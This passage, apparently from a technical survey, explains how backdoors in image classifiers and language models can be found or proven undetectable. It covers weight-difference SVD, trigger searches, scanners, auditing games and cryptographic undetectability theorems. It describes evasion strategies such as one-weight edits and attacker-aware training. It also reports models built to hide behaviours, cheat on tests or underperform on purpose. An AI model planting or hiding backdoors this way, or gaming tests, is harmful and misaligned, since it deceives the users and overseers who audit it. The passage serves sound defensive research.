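She can also act without deciding whether the network has a backdoor, by deleting every neuron that is silent on S. This removes the backdoor if there is one, and the proof that the edit doesn't change the outputs on S shows that the deletion doesn't either. Tyukin and colleagues recommend this general kind of pruning. In their CIFAR-10 network, 85 of the 128 neurons in the attacked layer could each be removed alone without changing any answers on the validation set. Those neurons may still be active, so removing all 85 together might do damage. Neurons that are silent on S can all be removed at once, because each contributes exactly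 zero to the outputs there.

Pruning neurons that are inactive on sample inputs can remove useful ones. A neuron that responds only to a legitimate input that occurs one time in a million has about a 90 percent chance of staying inactive on 100,000 random samples. Deleting it would harm the network, but testing on the same samples would not detect the harm.

An edit that has no effect on ordinary inputs is one of the easiest to remove, because pruning targets neurons that those inputs leave inactive. An attacker who expects pruning can instead choose a neuron that is occasionally active, as OneFlip does. That neuron would survive, but the edit would slightly change the network's output on ordinary inputs, so the exact proof would no longer apply.

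### Common triggers and wider tests

Uniform sampling makes triggers seem rarer than they are. Real text isn't random tokens, and an attacker may want a trigger that appears in other people's inputs, such as a company's name. If the trigger appears in one document in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 documents has a 95 percent chance of containing it, though someone would still have to notice that the model's response was wrong. Inputs that resemble the trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the robot experiments of Zhao and colleagues, an orange mug often set off a backdoor meant for a red one, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments above, ordinary photographs activated the attack neuron in seven of 20 attempts.

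How easily analysis on ordinary inputs misses the change depends on who chooses the trigger. With control over the input, an attacker can choose an extremely rare trigger. In a one-bit attack on an image classifier, the attacker has less choice, but the optimised patterns are still unlikely to occur in a natural photograph.

The analyst can also test a wider range of inputs by adding noise, unusual images or text in rare formats. In the exact case, a single input with a projection above 5 is enough to show a difference between the two networks. For a linear model, wider tests can detect any change to the weights. A linear model of 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 pixel weights, and lighting one pixel at a time reveals each of them, including one that clean images never use.

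There is no such shortcut for a network with ReLU neurons. Suppose a neuron adds up five particular pixels and subtracts 4.5, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 1. Lighting four of them isn't enough to activate it; all five must be bright. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784. Lighting the whole image would activate the neuron, but the attacker can prevent this by giving the other pixels negative weights.

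An analyst who chooses her inputs after examining the network does not have to try all these combinations. The theorems on stealth attacks do not apply to her, because they concern an owner who fixes the validation set in advance and compares only outputs.

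## What can be found by reading the weights or searching for triggers

Instead of relying on ordinary inputs, an analyst can examine the stored weights or use an optimiser to choose inputs. The silent-neuron proof doesn't cover either method. How well they work depends largely on whether she has a reference copy of the network and what traces the attacker's method leaves.

### Subtracting the reference copy

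Take a last layer in which four neurons feed three class scores. The attacker makes the same change as in the example released with OneFlip, raising the weight from the fourth neuron to the "dog" score from 0.107 to 1.707. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives the difference matrix ΔW:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
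| Chicken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ, ordered by size. In each piece, v is a pattern of inputs, u is the pattern of outputs it produces, and σ is the strength of the connection. This matrix has only one piece:

ΔW = 1.6 · u vᵀ, with u = (0, 0, 1) and v = (0, 0, 0, 1).

The vector v selects the fourth neuron and u selects the dog score, which are the two ends of the edited connection. For a list of activations a, the edit adds ΔW a = 1.6 · a₄ · u to the scores. If the fourth neuron's activation is 10, the dog score is 16 higher than in the original network.

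When only one entry has changed, the decomposition shows nothing more than the table does. But the entry's position also helps the analyst find the trigger. She can optimise an image to activate the fourth neuron, as the OneFlip attacker did, and check whether the network classifies it as a dog. Her pattern may differ from the attacker's, but if the edited network classifies the image as a dog and the original does not, the result demonstrates the backdoor. This step is harder in a language model because she has to find text that activates the neuron.

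### When fine-tuning has changed every weight

Fine-tuning changes millions of weights at once, so SVD, which picks out the main directions of the change, is more useful than a list of the changed entries. *Watch the Weights* applies SVD to the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned language model and those of its base model. In each layer, the method examines the two matrices that write into the list of numbers shared by all layers, and keeps the 20 strongest u vectors from each. While the model is in use, a monitor measures how closely the activations align with each vector and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

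False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs. If n inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 inputs.

The tests used models in which a trigger switches off the refusal of harmful requests. The monitor first saw ordinary conversations, then triggered prompts.

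| How the backdoor got into the model | Triggered replies flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 66.7–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds | 56.4–98.6% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback, one kind | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The 66.7 percent came from a model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Ordinary conversations also contain these words, which probably widened the range that the monitor treated as normal. The result was much better with different trigger words.

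The same work shows why it helps to start from the weights. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, principal component analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when given 313 triggered examples, but failed when given 10. A direction taken from the weight difference separated them cleanly without using any examples.

The monitor can flag a trigger only when it appears in an input, so it can catch an attack in progress, but a buyer can't use it to learn in advance that the model has a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan, who developed the method, also used it to audit three popular models by reading the conversations that aligned most strongly with each direction. In OLMo 7B they found an unexpected amount about marketing and about prompts for image generators, and traced both to its published training data. They acknowledge that this kind of audit can't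 reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the conversations, and that the method is not robust against an attacker who knows it. Such an attacker could disguise which weights in the two models correspond, although the size of the resulting difference would then look suspicious.

For a one-weight edit in one of the examined matrices, the strongest direction would be a single entry in the shared list. Suppose the list has a vector length of 50 and this entry stays between −5 and 5 on ordinary inputs, so the alignment never exceeds 0.1. A trigger that raises the entry from 0 to 16 gives an alignment of about 0.3, and the monitor flags it. The monitor would miss the trigger if the entry already varied that much on ordinary inputs. An edit to the last layer, like OneFlip's, is outside the examined matrices, though an analyst with the base model could easily compare that layer too.

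### Without a reference copy

An analyst who can't subtract the original model's weights has to find the edited weight among all the others. This may be feasible in a small classifier, because a last-layer weight of 1.707 would stand out among a few thousand that are mostly below 1.

In a large language model, the same test produces far too many candidates. If 7 billion weights followed a normal distribution, about 4,000 of them would lie more than five standard deviations from the average by chance. Real models also have super weights and thousands of other large weights that nobody planted. An attacker can also avoid extreme values. The bit flips in *SBFA*, for example, kept the changed weight within the normal range for its layer. To recognise such an edit, the analyst would have to predict the weight's original value, and training doesn't determine individual weights precisely enough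 for that.

*Watch the Weights* includes a version of its method that applies SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights, without the base model. This version's detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

Another option is to build a substitute for the missing copy. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume to be clean, which may come from a different family than the suspect model. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. This teaches it the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gives it no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger collection of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

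In one test model, prompts that express an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter trigger a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. The mismatch was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts on triggered prompts, and 3.7 above it on prompts chosen as near misses. A defender who has never seen the trigger may therefore still notice a cluster of related prompts near the top of the ranking. Across eight backdoored models, the quality of the ranking was between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger is a fixed string. Only two of the 518 groups of prompts were even loosely related to that model's backdoor.

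The method uses activations, so it needs some prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and his co-authors specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a topic such as Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string. If a one-weight edit acts through a neuron that is inactive on every prompt in the collection, the suspect model's activations on those prompts are the same as before the edit, and the ranking can't reveal the backdoor.

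Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the public one on prompts near the trigger. The attacker couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tested only one strategy, for a backdoor put in by training.

### Searching for a small patch

Neural Cleanse, a trigger-search tool from 2019, needs neither a reference copy nor the attacker's data. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In an honest classifier, it should take a large change to make every photograph look like a dog, while in a backdoored one a small patch may be enough. For each class t, the tool looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is

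x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Over a set of clean images, the tool minimises

(loss for classifying x′ as t) + λ · Σ|m|.

The first term favours patterns that send images to class t, the second favours small masks, and λ sets the balance between them.

The tool then compares the mask sizes of all the classes. Suppose nine of ten classes need masks of 58 to 65 pixels and "dog" needs only 12. If the median size is 60.5 pixels and the median distance from it is 2, the tool multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 3. The dog mask is 48.5 pixels below the median, or about 16 of these units. The usual threshold is 2, so the tool reports a backdoor with "dog" as its target.

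This test assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern that works on most images, covers few pixels, and leads to one class or a small number of classes. The yellow square on the stop sign fits these assumptions well, but a faint pattern spread over the whole image does not, because its mask is large. If most classes have their own triggers, the median mask size shrinks too and no class stands out. Some later tools don't need the clean images and use an image-generating model to keep the candidate patterns coherent, but they still have to find a pattern.

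A one-weight backdoor should make the target class's pattern easier to find. By the earlier inequality, a pattern works when the weight times the neuron's activation exceeds the target's gap. If the gap is 12, raising the weight from 0.107 to 1.707 lowers the activation the pattern must produce from about 112 to 7. The optimiser may then find a smaller mask than before, unless it already had an easier route through other neurons. But the defender has no earlier mask for comparison, so she can compare only with the other classes. Some of those may have small masks even in a network without a backdoor, as Li and colleagues' tests on unedited networks suggest.

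### Searching for words when the objective is known

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools that work for classifiers with a few classes work poorly with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. Trying each token on its own is still feasible, since 100,000 tokens and 150 test prompts require 15 million trials, but trying every pair would require 1.5 trillion.

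Knowing what the attacker wants helps a defender find a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume in *ToxScreen* that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no reference copy or training data and doesn't know for certain that the model has a backdoor. They fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests, classify harmful requests as safe, write in a negative tone, or disparage a particular person.

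The researchers' simplest method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate what a real search would achieve, because the researchers included the planted trigger in the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. The results show that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates.

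Even recognizing the trigger sometimes failed, because other tokens also worked. In the version of Qwen3-4B that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97 percent of random tokens flipped the answer. When the same base model had a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Methods that use the model's gradients to build a string never recovered the trigger. They found general *jailbreaks*, inputs that get around a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

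To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues look at how the model's refusal depends on its weights. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the model's internal refusal signal is active for parameters θ and input x. They calculate the size of

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which measures how much a small change in the input alters the refusal signal's sensitivity to the weights. Their hypothesis is that a planted trigger sends the computation around the refusal mechanism, so this quantity falls, whereas a jailbreak tends to leave the mechanism engaged and merely lowers its output. Keeping only the tokens that reduced it by at least 20 percent removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. In a post about an earlier stage of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan of this kind recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time, against 0 percent for two gradient methods.

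The post also argues that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attack's objective, because every language model contains countless conditional behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a tool that looks for any sudden change of behaviour would report that too. Haselhorst and his co-authors disagree and assume no knowledge of the behaviour. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A tool can list unusual behaviour without knowing what is malicious, but someone then has to read the list, and a longer list takes more time and makes a real backdoor easier to overlook.

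Many of the poisoned models in *ToxScreen* also became easier to jailbreak in general, and scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark changed by up to 10 points. Hughes and his co-authors suggest that defenders could use such changes as a warning. A OneFlip edit barely affects accuracy, so it gives much less warning of this kind.

They also tried to train backdoors that keep the model's internals on ordinary inputs close to those of the original. This worked for the negative tone in the smaller models, with an average attack success rate of about 68 percent. For refusals, the rate was about 9 percent, compared with 39 percent under ordinary poisoning, and every 8-billion-parameter model they tried lost much of its general ability. Training a backdoor under this constraint can therefore weaken the backdoor or damage the model. An attacker who edits one weight leading out of a silent neuron keeps the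 internals unchanged on ordinary inputs without any such training.

### A scanner that uses leaked training data

Bullwinkel and the other Microsoft researchers narrow the search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own outputs. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. They prompt the model with the markers that normally come before a user's message, collect 510 outputs using different sampling settings, and test strings that recur in them as possible triggers.

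The scanner ranks the candidates by three signs:

- The trigger's tokens draw attention mainly to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write next.
- Its output differs greatly from what it writes without the candidate.

A defender can do all of this without a reference copy, knowledge of the objective or further training. The defender also doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate the backdoors it studies.

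According to AI News, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose triggers produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the scanner would have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms even if its true false-alarm rate were 20 percent. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be used alongside other defences.

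The leak doesn't happen in every model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested for it on one of their own backdoors, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. They also note that the scanner applies only to backdoors made by poisoning data. A one-weight edit involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. It may also be hard to set off with an approximate trigger if the chosen neuron is selective enough.

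A related approach looks for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. In a model trained to give a fixed reply, each token of the reply strongly predicts the next, so a scanner that guesses the first token may recover the rest. This approach also depends on an association learned in training.

### Auditors and models with hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, people try to find out what is wrong with a model without being told. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden tendency to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In another game that year, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

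Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses a language model as the auditor. Its 56 test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were trained further not to reveal it. The auditor could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

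| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Chat plus steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use the model's internals. The five interpretability tools, which do, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models given the stronger training.

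Part of the problem was the auditor, which was itself a language model. For a model that cheats on programming tests, sparse autoencoders revealed a pattern related to the format of such tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. The results therefore measure how well this particular auditor used the tools, and a better one might find more with them.

The tools that analysed activations, including sparse autoencoders, mostly used 50 generic prompts, the kind of evidence described in the argument against interpretability. Most of the behaviours have no secret trigger, but one comes close, in which the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at the AI company Anthropic. None of the interpretability tools helped to find this behaviour. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who claimed to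 work at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. As with Microsoft's scanner, the clue came from what the model had learned in training.

Activation-based tools work much better with triggered inputs, which a defender rarely has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models in which a fixed sequence switches the output from English to French or German. The autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, so finding one does not by itself explain how the backdoor works.

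### Tests on one-parameter edits

The tests of these tools on language models used behaviours acquired through training, and differed in what they gave the defender.

| Work | Source of the hidden behaviour | What the defender has | Contact with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Watch the Weights* | fine-tuning | the base model | only when someone uses it |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | mostly fine-tuning | a public substitute model | prompts related to it |
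| Hughes and colleagues | fine-tuning | the attacker's objective | included among the candidates |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | fine-tuning | the model files | leaked by the model |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | the model and an automated auditor | none supplied |

Sheshadri and colleagues used LoRA at rank 64, which still trains millions of parameters. They note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more diffusely. A one-weight edit leaves far less to find in the parameters than either kind of change, and it involves no training data that an auditor could recover.

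*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) comes somewhat closer because it evaluates detection on models backdoored by editing the weights directly, as well as on poisoned and fine-tuned models. But direct editing can still change a great many weights, as it did in *BadEdit*.

The most direct evidence on backdoors made by changing a single weight is still the visual comparison of Neural Cleanse patterns that Li, Luo and Zeng published with their one-bit attack. It covers only one tool, run by the people who designed the attack. A fairer test would mix edited and unedited copies of several public classifiers and give them to analysts who have neither the originals nor the triggers. OneFlip's released code and the public models it attacks would make such a test fairly easy to run.

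## Whether any method can guarantee that a model has no backdoor

Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoored models in its test, but that result doesn't show how well it would detect other backdoors, including those designed by an attacker who has studied the scanner. A guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient detector can provide such a guarantee for certain kinds of network, though related work has found settings in which a guarantee is possible.

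### What a guarantee has to specify

A guarantee that a model has no backdoor must specify what the attacker knows and can change, what the detector can see, what counts as a clean model, and how often the detector may be wrong. For example, suppose a buyer compares her copy of a model with the maker's original file, number by number. The attacker may know anything and change any part of the copy, the detector sees every parameter, the original file counts as clean, and the error rate is zero. This comparison detects all tampering after release, even a change to one bit, but it can't detect a backdoor that the maker put in the original.

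Without the original file, a detector has to judge a single model and will sometimes be wrong. Its *advantage* measures how well it separates the two cases:

advantage = |Pr(it flags a backdoored model) − Pr(it flags a clean model)|.

A detector that flags 90 percent of backdoored models and 40 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of 0.

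A security guarantee means that a detector will have few misses and few false alarms against every attacker in a stated class, including those who know the detector. An undetectability theorem shows instead that some attacker can plant a backdoor against which every efficient detector does barely better than guessing. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Like a guarantee, such a theorem holds only in the setting it specifies, so it doesn't rule out guarantees in other settings.

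### Detectors that see only inputs and outputs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved the first theorems of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One covers *black-box* detectors, which can submit inputs and read outputs but can't see the parameters. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under that assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to a network trained in any way, and no efficient black-box detector can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. The key holder can trigger the backdoor by slightly altering any input.

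This theorem also covers a tester who chooses each input after seeing the previous answers, which the stealth-attack theorems do not. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, so someone who has collected many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with the example of a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for approving loans. The consultancy could sell guaranteed approval to applicants by telling them which small details to change in their records. The bank's tests on past applications would not reveal this, so its obvious next step is to ask for the model's parameters.

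The black-box theorem does not apply to a bank that has the model's weights. For example, a crude backdoor that checks the input for a password has to store that password somewhere in the model, where an analyst might find it. The theorem is therefore a reason to look inside the model, but it does not establish whether looking will help.

### Detectors that see every parameter

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to a *white-box* detector, which has the complete model. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights and a related method called random Fourier features, which passes the input through fixed random waves and trains only the part of the model that follows. The attacker draws the random numbers from a tampered distribution. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from the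 one used in honest training.

An undetectable backdoor may still give its owner little advantage over anyone else. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in one of these white-box constructions, someone without the backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the maker obfuscates the network before releasing it. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. If both this and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then every process that trains a network and then obfuscates it has a backdoored counterpart that efficient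 detectors can't distinguish from it. The backdoor is also non-replicable. A version for language models also assumes a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

The theorem compares an obfuscated clean network with an obfuscated backdoored one. An analyst would struggle to understand even the clean one, because obfuscation is meant to prevent that. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that obfuscation of this strength is still far from practical. The theorem would matter most if makers began obfuscating their models to protect trade secrets. Buyers who wanted to be able to inspect a model could refuse obfuscated ones.

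### A backdoor hidden in noise

*Sparse Backdoor*, the attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, works on networks closer to those people use. It changes the fully connected layers at the end of a trained image classifier. For each neuron or class score it affects, the attack adds random noise and a random multiple of one hidden direction to the incoming weights. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that produces activations along that direction.

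The clean model for comparison is the original network with only the noise added. To tell the two apart, a detector has to solve a statistical problem called *Sparse PCA*. Imagine t lists of d random numbers. Either all the numbers are independent with variance 1, or the lists vary more along one hidden direction, with variance 1 + θ, and that direction involves only k of the d positions. The standard assumption is that when k is at most about √d and θ is far below

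k · √(log d / t),

no efficient algorithm can tell which case it faces with more than a vanishing advantage. Trying every possible set of positions would be hopeless. For d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 2 × 10³⁸ sets.

Anyone with an efficient detector for Sparse Backdoor under the theorem's conditions could use it to solve Sparse PCA, which is assumed to have no efficient solution. This is true of detectors designed with full knowledge of the attack, and even of those that have the original weights. The evidence for the assumption comes from another problem that researchers have failed to solve efficiently, which is finding a small group of mutual acquaintances planted in a large random social network.

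The theorem states only that the advantage tends to zero as the layers grow. It gives no figure for a network of a particular size, and its authors acknowledge that the bound is weaker than cryptographers usually require.

The experiments covered nine combinations of network and image set, each repeated with ten random seeds. All figures are average percentages.

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
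|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small convolutional network | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | small convolutional network | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | small convolutional network | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
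| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Success on the traffic signs (GTSRB) varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

Three trigger-search tools, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had a mean advantage of 0.12 in separating the backdoored networks from the noise-added ones. Part of that advantage would arise by chance, because the measure ignores the sign of the difference and each comparison used only ten pairs of models. FeatureRE added almost nothing to the mean because in most settings it flagged every model or none. UNICORN did best, with a mean of 0.21. Its highest advantage was 0.5, for ResNet-18 models on SVHN, where it flagged nine of ten backdoored models and four of ten clean ones.

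### What a defender could still see

The networks in these experiments don't appear to meet the theorem's conditions. In the theorem, the detector can test models on ordinary images, and noise alone hardly changes their accuracy. On SVHN, the noise-added ResNet-18 averaged 94.3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored version averaged 85.2 percent with a standard deviation of 5.2. Rejecting every ResNet-18 that scores below 93 percent would catch most of the backdoored ones and pass nearly all the clean ones. A real buyer might not know what accuracy to expect, but the theorem's detector has that information. This test would work much less well on the vision transformers, which lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

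The hidden signal is also far stronger than the theorem allows. The theorem requires θ to become negligible relative to k · √(log d / t) as layers grow. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, d is 512, k is 22 and t is 10, so this expression is about 17. Under the published settings, θ was at least 419 times k, or about 9,200. The paper argues that θ does not grow faster than k, but the theorem's condition is stricter.

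A defender who has the original weights can see that someone has changed the model, because even harmless noise alters the numbers, and she can simply use the original. The theorem is about whether she can tell if the change contains a backdoor or only noise. At the experimental settings, she probably could. Subtracting the original weights leaves noise with a squared length of about 512 for each class, compared with an average of about 9,200 for the hidden signal, so roughly 95 percent of the squared difference would lie along a single direction. Singular value decomposition would produce one component far larger than the rest, while pure noise would produce ten of similar size. The experiments didn't include this test. An appendix does recover the hidden direction by decomposition, but it subtracts the noise-added copy rather than the original weights, so the noise cancels exactly.

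A weaker signal might satisfy the theorem, but the attack would succeed less often. Even then, the result would depend on which model counts as clean. The proof treats the noise-added network as clean because it gives the same answers as the original, and in the experiments the two agreed on between 97.2 and almost 100 percent of test images. A detector that flags the backdoor must therefore also flag these harmless networks. But honest suppliers don't normally add noise to finished models, so a buyer who expects no such networks from them could tolerate these false alarms. The theorem does not show that she couldn't tell a backdoored network from the ones honest suppliers actually release.

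### A result that holds against unlimited computing power

The theorems so far assume that the detector has limited time. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a *statistical* result, which holds even for a detector that can compute forever. It covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses n inputs into a much smaller number m.
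- The remaining layers keep distances roughly intact, so that different activations can't become nearly identical outputs, or nearly identical ones very different outputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like pixel values.

For such a network, the maker can hide a secret pattern z in the first layer. Any detector's advantage in distinguishing the result from a network without the pattern is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is about 0.1 when n is 10,000 and m is 100.

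Adding the backdoor's z to any input changes the input considerably but leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas the yellow square on the stop sign changes the output. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different items as the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, and the advantage of having z grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m.

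The theorem does not cover ordinary classifiers. The last layer of a ten-class network usually reduces many activations to ten scores, so very different activations can produce the same scores. Plain ReLU also breaks the second condition, because it turns all negative numbers into 0. The demonstration therefore used a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 values. At that size √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem gives little information about how well the backdoor is hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues leave an exact estimate for such cases to future work.

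### Many weights and one weight

All these constructions change many parameters. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, Sparse Backdoor changes all 5,120 weights of the last layer. The clothing network's first layer has 200,704 weights, which the attacker samples jointly to fit the secret pattern. Hiding the backdoor depends on using many weights, because their noise conceals the regularity among them.

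The claim that changing one weight can create a backdoor is independent of the claim that a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient detector, so disproving one would not affect the other. Some efficient detector might still find one-weight backdoors, and the undetectability theorems do not show that changing a single weight is enough to create a backdoor.

A toy calculation suggests what a theorem about a one-weight edit might look like. Suppose that, given all the other weights in a network, training without tampering leaves one weight normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If an attacker raises that weight by 0.02, no detector can have an advantage above 0.16, because the original and edited distributions overlap heavily. If the attacker raises it by 1.6, as in the example released with OneFlip, the shift is 32 standard deviations and detection is almost certain. A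 one-weight backdoor usually needs a large change, which makes it harder to hide. However, nobody knows the distribution of one untampered weight given millions of others, which makes detection difficult for the defender.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Instead of certifying a model in advance, a defender can examine each input and try to recognise the one that triggers the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this as a game:

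1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender knows the function she has been given and can run it on further ordinary inputs, but she never sees both functions.

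The attacker is not allowed to choose the trigger, because otherwise he could make the two cases look identical. If he knew the trigger before choosing f, he could pick an f that answers "yes" only on the trigger and an f* that answers "yes" only on some other random input. In either case, the defender would almost always see a function with a single "yes" and an input on which it answers "no". Since the backdoor replaces f's unusual "yes" on the trigger with an ordinary "no", she could do no better than guess.

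With a random trigger, and no limit on computing time, defence depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. The *VC dimension* measures this. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible list of yes-or-no answers. For straight lines that divide a plane into "yes" and "no" halves, it is 3. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of a correct decision is

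max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes negligible beside 1/VC.

To check a suspicious input, the defender labels a sample of ordinary inputs with the function she was given, uses those labels to predict the function's normal output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. She repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs. With enough votes, the bounds in the proof then limit her chance of wrongly rejecting an ordinary input to 1 percent and her chance of missing the trigger to about 2 percent.

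Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger, but rarity helps the defender here because she learns normal behaviour from samples. The less often the backdoored function f* differs from the original function f, the fewer of those samples it corrupts.

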